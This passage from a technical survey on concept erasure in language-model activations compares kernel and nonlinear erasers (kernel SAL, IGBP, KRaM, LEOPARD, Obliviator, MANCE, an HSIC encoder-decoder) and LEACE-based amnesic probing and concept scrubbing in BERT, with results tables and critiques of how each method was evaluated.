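The features of the degree-3 kernel (γx·y + α)³ are the products of up to three entries of the input vector. Changing γ and α, as long as both stay positive, only rescales these features. Rescaling doesn't affect what a linear predictor can do with them, so class means that are equal under one setting are equal under every other. After erasure with γ = 0.05 and α = 1, an SVM with the same settings scored 49%, while one with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3 scored 98% on the same vectors. The class means must therefore have differed under the eraser's own kernel,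 and the first SVM failed to use that difference.

Scale probably explains why. The weight of the squared similarity (x·y)² is 0.0075 in the first kernel and 0.225 in the second, thirty times as much, while the weight of x·y itself is about the same. The first kernel is close to linear, and an SVM would need very large weights to exploit its nonlinear features. The Gaussian kernel is also close to linear on vectors of length 1 when γ is small. If this explanation is right, the same kernel should recover more gender as γ increases, and it did:

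| Kernel of both eraser and adversary | Smallest γ | Middle γ | Largest γ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 49% | 49% | 54–56% |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 49% | 53–72% | 88–93% |
| Gaussian | 49% | 68% | 89% |
| Laplace | 62% | 77% | 88% |

The three values of γ are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 for polynomial kernels and 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for the other two. The averages of 59% to 75% in the earlier table therefore combine settings where an adversary using the same kernel recovered none of the erased information with settings where it recovered nearly all of it. Running the small-γ Gaussian adversary on vectors from the linear eraser would be a useful control. If it also scored 49% there, kernel erasure would have added no protection even against its own kernel.

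The protection in kernel space was lost somewhere in the mapping back to activations. Deleting one direction was enough by the method's own standard, since it can equalize the means of two classes, and the 50.59% score suggests that it did. But the deletion removes very little information. Two activations have the same erased features only if their bumps differ by a multiple of w. Because bumps at different points are linearly independent under an exact Gaussian kernel, at most one pair of activations can satisfy that. The erased features therefore still determine the activation almost everywhere, and with it the gender label, whereas an ordinary linear eraser merges all activations that differ only along its deleted direction. This does not contradict the theorem about characteristic kernels, because the theorem concerns the features of actual activations, and the eraser's output is generally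 not the feature vector of any activation.

The approximation also removes the guarantee. A map to 1,024 features compares distributions only by the averages of those features, and infinitely many different distributions share the same averages. Even with a perfect pre-image, the representations could still depend on gender.

The clearest evidence suggests that the pre-image step makes the erased concept recoverable. A linear classifier scored 50.59% on the erased kernel features, but SVMs with the same kernel scored up to 93% on the pre-image network's output. Some of that increase could come from the kernel approximation, because the SVMs used the exact kernel. The linear eraser is a cleaner case because a linear kernel has an exact pre-image, but a linear adversary still reached 54%.

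Ravfogel and colleagues report that the features of the network's output differed from the erased features by only 1.8% on average, measured as squared error relative to squared length. Gender information could easily fit within this error. Under a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.1, two orthogonal unit vectors have similarity exp(−0.2), or 0.82. About four fifths of the squared length is therefore common to all words, and an error of 1.8% of the total is about a tenth of the part that distinguishes one word from another.

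Ravfogel and colleagues point out that they could not run a different kernel adversary on the erased features without first finding pre-images. A small neural network, however, could take the 1,024 erased features directly as input, which would test whether gender information survives the deletion or reappears only in the mapping back to pre-images. If the network recovered gender, the information would have survived the deletion, as the argument about bumps predicts. In that case, a better pre-image network would not help, and the eraser would have to make the class averages of Φ(r(x)) equal for the final vectors r(x) themselves. Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, is designed to pursue this goal directly.

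### Kernel SAL

Shao and colleagues also extended their linear eraser SAL to kernels. In kernel space, SAL's matrix of covariances between activation and label may be infinitely large, but the eigenvectors of a finite matrix give its leading directions. That matrix is

$$K_\phi K_\psi$$

where both factors are n × n tables for the n examples, one of kernel similarities between activations and the other of similarities between labels. Kernel SAL deletes the first k directions and describes each example by n − k remaining coordinates. It needs neither an adversarial game nor a pre-image network. The price is that its output is not an ordinary activation, so any classifier has to learn from the new coordinates, and a transformer's next layer cannot accept them.

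On GloVe vectors, with the same kind of gender labels, Shao and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Kernel | Before erasure | One direction deleted | Two directions deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 100% | 100% | 50.2% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 44.5% |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.1 | 95.7% | 86.3% | 50.2% |

After linear SAL, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender even with 30 directions deleted. The paper concludes that kernel SAL effectively removes nonlinear information.

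That conclusion is broader than the test behind it. In each row, the classifier used the reduced features of the same kernel that was used for erasure, so the result is comparable to the 50.59% that Ravfogel and colleagues measured inside kernel space, not to their test against other kernels. A linear classifier fails on these features because their class means are nearly equal, but a neural network might succeed. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only the nonlinearities of the chosen kernel and that an adversary using other nonlinearities might still succeed.

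The polynomial result, an accuracy of 44.5%, is also odd. On 4,500 test words split equally between the labels, that is too far below 50% to be sampling error. Reversing every answer would give 55.5%, so the erased features still carried some information about gender. This can happen if the eraser equalizes class means over the training and test words together. Any small difference between the class means in the training words then has the opposite sign in the test words, so a classifier that learns from it does worse than chance on the test words.

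The fairness experiments give little support for using kernels. Kernel erasure required so much computation that Shao and colleagues used only 15,000 training examples, which took about five hours on one processor. With two directions deleted, the polynomial kernel kept profession accuracy on BERT vectors at 77% and reduced the gap in true-positive rates between women and men from 0.33 to 0.25. Linear SAL, with more training data, had reduced it from 0.21 to 0.09. With the Gaussian kernel, profession accuracy rose from 61% to 68% after erasure, and the gap widened from 0.23 to 0.31. Shao and colleagues observed heavy overfitting with this kernel and suggest that deleting directions may have pruned an overly rich set of features, so the wider gap may be due more to the classifier's poor fit than to gender.

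## Nonlinear erasers since 2023 and what they cost

The 2022 kernel eraser hid gender within its own feature space, but gender became readable again once a network turned the erased features into an ordinary vector. Newer nonlinear erasers work directly on the output vector. They measure how much it still reveals about the concept and keep changing the vector until that measure is close to zero. They differ in what they measure and in how they preserve the other information in the activation.

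### IGBP, KRaM and LEOPARD

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov introduced iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) in 2023. As Avitan and colleagues describe it, IGBP trains a nonlinear probe, moves every activation towards the probe's decision boundary, and repeats this with a new probe. If f(x) is the probe's score, positive for one class and negative for the other, a move is

$$x\ \mapsto\ x-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

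When f is linear with no constant term, IGBP's move is the same as INLP's projection and lands exactly on the boundary. The move usually misses the boundary if f is curved. In the four-cluster example, where the biographies sit at the corners of a square and the sign of x1x2 gives the gender, a probe could learn f(x) = x1x2. The move then takes each corner halfway to the origin, which leaves the sign unchanged, and further rounds shrink the square without ever merging its corners. On the 13 language models that Avitan and colleagues tested, IGBP left an average of 9.4 points of leakage, compared with 13.8 for INLP, when accuracy on a control attribute was allowed to fall by at most 3 points.

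KRaM, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also published in 2023, relies on rate-distortion, the number of bits needed to describe a set of vectors to a fixed precision. This number is large when the vectors are spread out. KRaM trains a transformation that spreads apart activations with similar concept labels, so that examples of one class no longer cluster. Akbari and colleagues found that it did not completely erase gender from the activations of BERT or Llama. On GPT-2, the accuracy of predicting profession fell almost to chance.

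LEOPARD, by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), uses an orthogonal projection, as some linear erasers do, but chooses it so that the classes' densities match, not just their means. In the four-cluster example, deleting x2 achieves this because x1 is +1 or −1 equally often in both classes. A projection can only delete whole directions, so if two classes differ only in how widely they spread along one direction, LEOPARD has to remove that direction and everything else it encodes.

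### How Obliviator works

Akbari and colleagues built Obliviator around the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between the kernel features of two variables. For a concept Z with values 0 and 1, it reduces to a comparison of class averages. If R is the eraser's output, Φ the feature map and p the share of examples with Z = 1, then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z)=p^2(1-p)^2\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(R)\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(R)\mid Z=0]\,\big\|^2$$

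Under a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, this value is zero only if R and Z are independent. Obliviator is designed to bring it close to zero.

It works in rounds. X is the original activation, X_i is the input to round i, and Y is a task label such as profession.

1. Train a new neural network, the encoder, whose output R_i minimizes

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R_i,Z)-\tau_0\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R_i,X)-\tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R_i,X_i)-\tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R_i,Y)$$

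2. Compute kernel features of R_i and discard every direction that covaries with Z. This is linear erasure in kernel space, much as in kernel SAL.
3. Among the remaining directions, solve an eigenvalue problem to find those that covary most with X_i, X and Y. Keep the m directions whose eigenvalues pass a threshold.
4. Use the m coordinates along those directions as X_{i+1}, the input to the next round.

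The weights τ set how much preservation counts relative to erasure. Without task labels, the terms involving Y drop out and the method runs unsupervised. Akbari and colleagues keep X and X_i in the objective even when they have Y, because HSIC combines many relationships into one number. Optimization can weaken or remove a weak relationship with Y without changing the total much, but the same information may count for more when measured against X. They optimize in rounds because the objective is not convex and its terms conflict, so a single optimization would probably end in a poor solution.

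An encoder can lower HSIC by shrinking its outputs, without erasing the concept. For the four clusters under a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between the class averages is (1 − exp(−4γ))², or 0.96 when γ = 1. If an encoder shrinks the square to a tenth of its size, the squared distance falls to 0.0015, but a probe that rescales its input can still predict gender perfectly. Simai and colleagues, whose method also uses HSIC, prevent this by scaling every output to length 1 before computing HSIC.

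Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on tweets labelled by dialect, a stand-in for race. The tweet tasks were to predict sentiment and whether a tweet mentions another user. After erasure with Obliviator, the best of several nonlinear probes scored close to chance on all three tasks. On BERT activations without task labels, the best competing eraser still left the probe 8 points from chance on the biographies, 9 on sentiment and 12 on mentions. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the task and gave the erasers task labels, these gaps were 14, 13 and 12 points.

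Erasure reduced task accuracy more without task labels than with them, and more on BERT's activations than on Llama's or DeepSeek's. On DeepSeek, with profession labels available, Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles two attributes and is not necessarily inherent in the data, which is only partly true.

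### What full independence must destroy

Suppose R is a function of the activation X and is independent of the concept Z. Writing H for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and treating X as discrete, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(X;R)=I(X;R\mid Z)\ \le\ H(X\mid Z)=H(X)-I(X;Z)$$

An eraser therefore has to discard at least as much information as the activation contained about the concept. This minimum is at most one bit for a two-valued concept, but the eraser may have to discard much more to make the erased activation independent of the concept.

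In the earlier example, 60% of women and 20% of men are nurses, everyone else is a surgeon, and there are equally many women and men. If the activation records only gender and occupation, it contains 1.85 bits. Gender accounts for 1 of these, so the bound would allow 0.85 bits to remain. But a deterministic function hides gender only if each of its outputs is equally common among women and men. Women split 60 to 40 and men 20 to 80, so the shares match only when everyone is grouped together, and the function must return the same output for everybody.

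The eraser has more options when activations also vary in other ways. It could use an irrelevant detail to pick out two thirds of the female nurses and make their activations look like those of surgeons. Then 20% of each gender would look like nurses, and a classifier would correctly identify the profession of 60% of the women and all of the men, or 80% overall.

No eraser can beat that figure. If R is independent of gender, a classifier that reads R must answer "nurse" at the same rate q for women and men. If the true shares are a and b, it misclassifies at least |a − q| of the women and |b − q| of the men. With equally many of each, its accuracy is at most

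$$1-\tfrac12\,|a-b|$$

With 28 professions, the total variation distance between the distributions of women's and men's professions replaces |a − b|. This limit depends only on the labels, so a better language model cannot raise it, though the model and the method do affect how close an eraser gets to it.

The limit is also relevant to another experiment by Akbari and colleagues. They varied the sampling of the tweets, and in the most skewed version described, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. Erasure then reduced sentiment accuracy more, which they attribute to a biased estimate of HSIC. But if half the tweets in such a sample are happy, full independence limits sentiment accuracy on it to 70%, even with a perfect estimate.

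Simai and colleagues simulated the same conflict and varied its strength. They drew three independent, normally distributed numbers, U0, U1 and U2, and defined a four-valued concept as the quartile of a mixture of U0 and noise. A fixed random network turned the numbers and the concept into a 16-entry activation. After nonlinear erasure, a probe for the concept stayed at chance for every mixture, and U1 and U2 remained almost perfectly readable. Only U0 became less readable, and the loss grew gradually as the concept depended more on U0. Even when the concept was exactly the quartile of U0, an eraser could in principle keep U0's position within its quartile, but not which quartile it was in.

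### An encoder whose decoder knows the concept

The bound on I(X;R) suggests a way to lose as little as possible. Simai and colleagues' method, from October 2026, trains an encoder e that turns the activation into a code R = e(X) of 512 numbers, and a decoder d that rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept label. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|X-d(R,Z)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z)$$

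Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not have to contain it. In the four-cluster example, the encoder could output only x1, which is independent of gender, and the decoder can recover x2 as x1 for women and −x1 for men.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and R is independent of Z, then no other function of X that is independent of Z retains more information about X. This follows from the bound, since perfect reconstruction means that R and Z together leave no uncertainty about X. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training will find a code that meets both conditions.

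The theory also needs two strong assumptions about the data. The activation must be a one-to-one function of the concept and everything else together, and the concept must be independent of everything else. The biographies violate the independence assumption because profession and gender are correlated. The one-to-one assumption means that the activation determines the concept exactly, which fails in the earlier example of two classes with standard deviations 1 and 3, where a value of 2 can come from either class.

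On the biographies, the method preserved more profession accuracy than Obliviator at similar gender accuracy, although it used no profession labels. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7% gender accuracy. Most figures below are approximate.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, encoder–decoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
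| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, probes predicted profession from BERT activations with 80.5% accuracy. Near-complete erasure lowered this by about 6 points with this method and by 20 to 24 points with Obliviator. Erasure was only partial in the Llama row, where the gender probe was still 9 points above chance. Simai and colleagues trained five versions of each configuration and reported the one with the best trade-off, so an average run would be somewhat worse.

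They used a stronger probe than most earlier studies, with five hidden layers. They also tested the BERT codes with a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a four-layer network, which recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. On the mention task, the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted dialect with 57.3% accuracy, about 7 points above chance. The four-layer network reached only 52.9%, so using it alone would have missed most of that leakage.

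Simai and colleagues also tested independence without training a probe. They computed HSIC on held-out tweets and compared it with the values they got after randomly shuffling the labels. They repeated this on 20 separate samples for each sample size. The test should reject independence on about one of the 20 by chance.

| Tweets per sample | Rejections, mention data | Rejections, sentiment data |
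|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Unedited BERT activations failed the test every time. The codes depend on dialect less, with HSIC at least 67 times lower, but they are not independent of it, so the theorem's conclusion applies to them only approximately.

### How MANCE works

MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues published in July 2026, protects other information differently. It assumes that activations from real text lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. For sycophancy, Avitan and colleagues estimated that this surface has between 34 and 53 dimensions, although the activations have hundreds or thousands of entries. They propose that an edit along the surface will damage other attributes less than an equally effective edit that moves off it.

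MANCE runs for 60 rounds. In each round it does the following for every activation x:

1. Take the current probe for the concept, a neural network with 512 hidden units. Every eight rounds, MANCE trains a new one from scratch on the edited activations.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of x among the original, unedited activations, and subtract their mean. A singular value decomposition then gives the directions v_1, …, v_r in which the neighbours vary most, with singular values σ_1, …, σ_r.
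3. Compute the gradient of the probe's score at x and scale it to length 1. Call the result u.
4. Keep only the part of u that lies along the neighbours' directions, and give more weight to directions in which they vary more:

$$w=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\sigma_\ell\,(v_\ell\cdot u)\,v_\ell,\qquad \hat w=\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

5. Move the activation along this direction:

$$x\ \mapsto\ x-\lambda\,(x\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,\qquad \lambda=\min\!\left(64,\ \frac{0.1\,\rho}{|x\cdot\hat w|}\right)$$

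No step is longer than a tenth of ρ, the mean distance from x to its neighbours. The number of directions r comes from the estimated dimension of the surface, with a minimum of 8. The neighbours always come from the unedited activations, so repeated edits can't gradually change which activations count as natural.

A λ of 1 would set the component of x along ŵ to zero. In the experiments, λ averaged about 29, so many of the steps went far past zero and reversed the component's sign.

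MANCE has two extended versions. MANCE+ runs LEACE first, and MANCE++ runs LEACE and then CovMatch, so the nonlinear rounds only have to remove what remains. Erasing gender from 12,000 activations from one model took MANCE++ about 475 seconds on a current GPU. Obliviator took 20 to 24 seconds, and LEACE took less than 4.

### MANCE++ against Obliviator

An eraser can always reach chance by destroying the activation, so Avitan and colleagues compare erasers at fixed limits on control damage. For an eraser that works in rounds, they pick the round within the limit that has the least leakage. If no round is within the limit, they exclude that setting from the average, and coverage is the number of settings that remain. The table gives results at a limit of 3 points for the 39 combinations of model and concept.

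| Eraser | Coverage | Mean leakage (points) | Settings at chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LEACE with CovMatch | 38 | 8.9 | 16 |
| IGBP | 38 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 39 | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE | 39 | 2.0 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 37 | 0.0 | 32 |

At a limit of 1 point, mean leakage was 1.4 points for MANCE+ over 38 settings, 1.6 for MANCE++ over 33, and 4.3 for Obliviator over all 39. The averages therefore cover different sets of settings.

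Obliviator's average hides a sharp divide between concepts. It brought the safety of responses close to chance in many models but left a lot of gender information. Here are some individual results at the 3-point limit:

| Model and concept | IGBP | Obliviator | MANCE++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B, gender | 2.1 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, gender | 8.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, gender | 4.1 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
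| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 9.4 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B, safety | 8.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

IGBP, which is worse than Obliviator on average, removed more gender information in all three of these models.

Another table in the same paper, which tests whether running MANCE after another eraser helps, appears to contradict this. It gives Obliviator a mean leakage of 0.0 at every limit, which leaves nothing for MANCE to remove. But Avitan and colleagues explain that this average excludes settings where Obliviator exceeded the limit, so it covers only 13 of the 39 settings at limits up to 5 points, and 19 at a limit of 10. The main comparison nevertheless reports results within the limit for all 39 settings, with 13 at chance, so the two tables cannot both be right about how many settings Obliviator completed within the limit. Neither table supports the claim that Obliviator erases everything while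 staying within a small limit.

Counting the settings that reach chance within the limit avoids the problem, because a setting over the limit then counts as a failure. For 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, with the five most correlated attributes as controls, the counts are:

| Limit on control damage | INLP | Obliviator | MANCE++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 26 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 points | 26 | 15 | 28 |
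| 5 points | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| 10 points | 26 | 34 | 36 |

Obliviator nearly matches MANCE++ when it is allowed to do more damage. At the strictest damage limit, INLP, a linear method from 2020, brings more attributes to chance than either. These counts probably overstate every method's success, because each test used only 300 photographs and measured accuracy, which can miss remaining information about rare attributes.

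All of these figures come from the MANCE paper itself and use a single type of probe, the small network also used to test LEACE. The paper's procedure may also favour MANCE. It evaluated each round on the test examples and reported the best one, which gave MANCE up to 60 attempts. As the results for LEACE showed, this probe sometimes gives every example the same answer even when information remains. One such failure among 60 rounds is enough to record a leakage of 0.0. Choosing the round on separate examples and testing it with several stronger probes would show how much of the advantage is real.

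Avitan and colleagues fitted each eraser on 7,200 examples, while Simai and colleagues trained Obliviator in batches of 16,384. Estimating statistical dependence takes many examples, so Obliviator may have been at a disadvantage in the smaller experiment. Simai and colleagues did not include MANCE in their comparison, so the two newest methods have not been tested directly against each other.

The evidence that MANCE works because it stays near natural activations is also weaker than it looks. Avitan and colleagues compared it with AmbCE++, a version that follows the probe's full gradient. AmbCE++ left 9.8 points of leakage at the 3-point limit and covered only 30 settings. But it also replaces MANCE's limit on the length of each step with one fixed multiplier, 29.31, for all activations. Its poor results could therefore come from badly sized steps, wrong directions, or both. A fair test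 would keep MANCE's limit on step length and change only the direction.

### Putting erased vectors back into a transformer

IGBP and MANCE move activations within their original space, and LEOPARD's projection can be written in the original coordinates, so their outputs fit the next layer. Obliviator's output may have the wrong number of entries. Even if the number matched, the output would be of little use to the next layer, because its entries are coordinates along newly chosen kernel features and the layer's fixed weights were trained on the original coordinates.

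Simai and colleagues' 512-number code doesn't fit either, but their decoder can turn it back into a full activation. The decoder needs a concept label, and using each example's true label would restore the concept. Giving every example the same label avoids this. The decoded activation then depends only on the code, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the concept than the code does.

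They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B while it generated text. They trained the method to separate toxicity from the rest of the model's final state, then decoded every state as non-toxic. The text became unusable, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding a state without changing its label did similar damage, so the damage came from small reconstruction errors repeated at every generated token. A larger code of 2,048 numbers, trained on the last four positions of each prompt, lowered perplexity to 10.9 and reduced the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.050.

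For their main generation results, they instead added the difference between two decoded versions to the original state h:

$$h'=h+\beta\,\big[\,d(e(h),\text{non-toxic})-d(e(h),\text{toxic})\,\big]$$

With β = 1, toxicity fell to 0.074 and perplexity rose only to 3.81. But this is steering rather than erasure, because the original state remains in the sum. A probe could still find the concept in h′ even if the code were independent of it.

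Full replacement did not hide toxicity completely either. New probes detected whether the original prompt was toxic with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for unedited states and 50% for chance. The topic of a prompt alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so hiding toxicity completely would require destroying information about the topic. Probe accuracy was lower, at 71.3%, after an affine method that matches the means and covariances of the two groups. But that map is invertible, so anyone who knows it can undo it, and probes reached 84.9% once it was undone. The 512-number code discards information, so its effect can't be undone this way.

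In these experiments, Simai and colleagues edited the state just before the model's output layer, because attention in later layers partly undoes an earlier edit by reading from unedited positions. No transformer layers follow that point, so the experiments avoid this recovery but also can't measure it.

The comparisons between nonlinear erasers use stored vectors from one layer, usually one vector per text. Testing MANCE inside a model would mean fitting it to the activations of individual tokens and editing all of them. Each token would need up to 60 neighbour searches and as many matrix decompositions. At the speed Avitan and colleagues report, which includes fitting, their implementation handles about 25 activations per second, so a 100-token passage would take around four seconds at one layer. They expect a version running entirely on the GPU to be several times faster.

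## Linear erasure inside a running model

A linear eraser requires one matrix multiplication per token, so researchers can run it inside a language model while the model processes text. In most such experiments, they erase part of speech or another grammatical property, then measure which words the model predicts or, less often, what new probes detect at later layers.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

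In their main experiments, Elazar and colleagues erased a property from the output of BERT's last layer. They used 100,000 labelled tokens to fit INLP, which repeatedly deletes the directions that a linear classifier uses to predict the property. They then applied the resulting projection to each word's final vector and passed the result to the layer that predicts words. No transformer layers came after the edit, so none could restore the property.

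The first control deletes as many random directions as the erasure removes. Erasing fine-grained part of speech (45 tags) cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while the random control cut it to 56.5%. Erasing named-entity labels cut accuracy from 94.0% to 83.1%, while the random control cut it to 92.6%.

The second control tests whether INLP removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues attached a short learned vector for the correct label to each edited activation and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse part of speech and 92.7% for fine-grained tags, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so erasing dependency labels had destroyed other information. The control can overstate how much information survived, because adding the labels and retraining raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original even with unedited vectors.

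The errors also look like a loss of part-of-speech information rather than general damage. With the word hidden from BERT, erasure cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Deleting random directions left determiners at 83.5% and conjunctions at 72.9%. After part-of-speech erasure, BERT put content words where function words belonged, predicting "rotate" for "and" and "say" for "of". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

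The size of the effect is less certain because INLP deletes so much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with all three erasers. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit.

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
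| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

The random controls for Mean Projection and LEACE, which delete at most 45 directions, all stayed within half a point of 94.1%. INLP used 779 projections for dependency labels and 765 for fine part of speech, and BERT's vectors have only 768 entries. Random deletion on that scale did more harm than INLP, so in this repetition INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses either property. LEACE did give such evidence, but the effect was much smaller. Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered the score by 4 points, whereas INLP lowered it by 21 here and by 32 in the original study.

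Even the smaller figures reflect more than lost information. Word prediction was 3 to 7 points worse after Mean Projection than after LEACE, although both should remove the same information. This is presumably because LEACE's replacement values better suit the output layer's fixed weights.

We can also infer from two of the published figures for coarse part of speech that the property survives LEACE in a nonlinear form. A new linear probe on the erased vectors identified the tag only 25.9% of the time, less than the 31.8% from always guessing the most common tag. But BERT's output layer still identified the word from the same vectors 90.2% of the time. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so looking up the predicted word's usual tag would give the right answer far more often than the probe did. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell had proved that this kind of leak through a predicted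 label is possible.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also repeated the test with the correct labels attached. Accuracy reached about 97% for all three properties after LEACE, and 87% to 97% after INLP. But to attach the labels, they had to alter BERT's prediction layer, and before retraining, the altered model predicted at most about 1% of words correctly after LEACE. Most of the rise to 97% may therefore come from the retraining. LEACE's 10-point advantage over INLP for dependency labels is more informative, since both erasers went through the same procedure.

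### Erasing at one layer and probing the later ones

Elazar and colleagues also tested directly whether later layers recover erased information. They fitted INLP to the activations of one of BERT's 12 layers, applied the projection at that layer, ran the remaining layers on the result, and trained a new probe on each remaining layer. They left out dependency labels and fine part of speech because erasing them would have required deleting too many dimensions.

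When BERT could see the words, its later layers recovered much of the erased information about coarse part of speech. After erasure at any of the first seven layers, probes at later layers scored only 5.7 to 12.7 points below their usual accuracy, which was above 80% at every layer. They therefore reached at least about 67%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag. After erasure at a layer in the second half of the network, later probes scored 16.6 to 46.4 points below their usual accuracy. Later layers also recovered less of the other three properties when the erasure came late.

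With the word hidden, the pattern for part of speech reversed. Erasure in the lower layers did the most lasting harm, and after erasure at layer 2, no later probe scored higher than 42.1%. The results for the other properties were mixed:

| Property | Erasure that later layers recovered least from, word hidden |
|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | Lower layers |
| Named-entity labels | Lower layers |
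| Beginnings of phrases | Upper layers |
| Ends of phrases | Lower and upper layers, but not the middle ones |

A plausible explanation for part of speech is that a visible word largely determines its own tag. INLP can make the tag unreadable to a linear probe at layer 3 while the vector still identifies the word, so later layers can recover the tag. When the word is hidden, BERT has to infer its tag from neighbouring words, and an early edit may disrupt that inference.

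The large recovery in the first case counts against the argument that a trained network cannot use what linear erasure leaves behind. But INLP is poorly suited to settling the matter, because Elazar and colleagues stopped it once a linear classifier came within a point of the majority baseline, which doesn't guarantee that the classes have equal means. Later layers could have amplified a small linear remainder, so the recovered tags may not have survived in nonlinear form. The marker tokens that Elazar and colleagues left unedited are a less likely source of the tags.

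Conversely, poor recovery might reflect damage. Elazar and colleagues describe no random-direction control for this test and did not hold the number of deleted dimensions constant across properties and layers. They also found that probes sometimes scored higher at a later layer than the erasure should have allowed, and advise caution about causal interpretations.

They then measured how erasure at each layer changed the final word predictions, this time relative to random deletion. When the words were visible, erasure at layer 11 caused the largest losses, 41.0 points for part of speech and 31.1 for named-entity labels. At some layers, erasure improved word prediction. When the word was hidden, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, named entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7.

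For part of speech, these results fit the recovery test. Early erasure, which later layers mostly repair, does little harm to visible words, but late erasure, which they don't repair, does a lot. Hidden words are harmed by erasure around layer 3, where recovery is poor. A linear probe would not have identified that layer, because the tags of hidden words become easy to read only towards the end of the network.

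### The same test with LEACE

Belrose and colleagues repeated the single-layer experiment with LEACE. They used 18 coarse tags and unmasked words, erased the tags at one layer of BERT at a time, and continued the forward pass to the word predictions. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 and still left the tags detectable.

LEACE changed BERT's accuracy and loss only mildly up to layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The random baseline deleted 18 directions, so it is a fair control for LEACE but not for INLP, whose peak at layer 6 may largely reflect damage from its larger deletion. Elazar and colleagues had found that INLP's effect peaked at layer 11 when they compared each erasure with a random deletion of the same size, which agrees with the LEACE result.

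Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech on BERT's predictions is concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes read the tags best at earlier layers. The recovery test suggests another interpretation. Suppose BERT relies on part of speech from layer 4 onwards, but layers 5 and 6 can rebuild the tags from the words. Erasing the tags at layer 4 would then barely change the output, while erasing them at layer 11 would change it more because only one layer remains to repair the loss. A peak at layer 11 could therefore mark where the model can no longer recover the tags, as well as where it uses them.

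Probes at the later layers would help separate these explanations, but the LEACE experiment measured only the output. If linear probes at layers 5 to 12 stayed at chance after LEACE at layer 4, the small effect of that erasure could not be due to later layers restoring the concept in linear form.

### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can rebuild an erased concept, one response is to apply a linear eraser at every layer. *LEACE* introduced this method, called concept scrubbing. Belrose and colleagues note that INLP can't be used this way because its damage accumulates across layers and turns the model's output into gibberish.

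The algorithm works through the model from the first layer to the last:

1. Run the labelled texts up to the current layer.
2. Fit LEACE to the activations there.
3. Apply the new eraser to those activations at once.
4. Pass the erased activations through the layer, and repeat with the result.

An edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so the simpler approach of fitting all the erasers on the unedited model can fail. Suppose that at layer 2 of the unedited model, the activations have two entries and the class means differ by (1, 1). The difference in the first entry is copied from layer 1, and a nonlinear unit produces the difference in the second from the classes' unequal spread. An eraser fitted to these activations deletes the direction (1, 1).

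Once an eraser is running at layer 1, the copied difference disappears, but the nonlinear unit still produces one, so the class means at layer 2 differ by (0, 1). Deleting the direction (1, 1) with an orthogonal projection turns this difference into (−0.5, 0.5), which a linear probe can detect. An eraser fitted in sequence is based on the difference (0, 1) and removes it completely.

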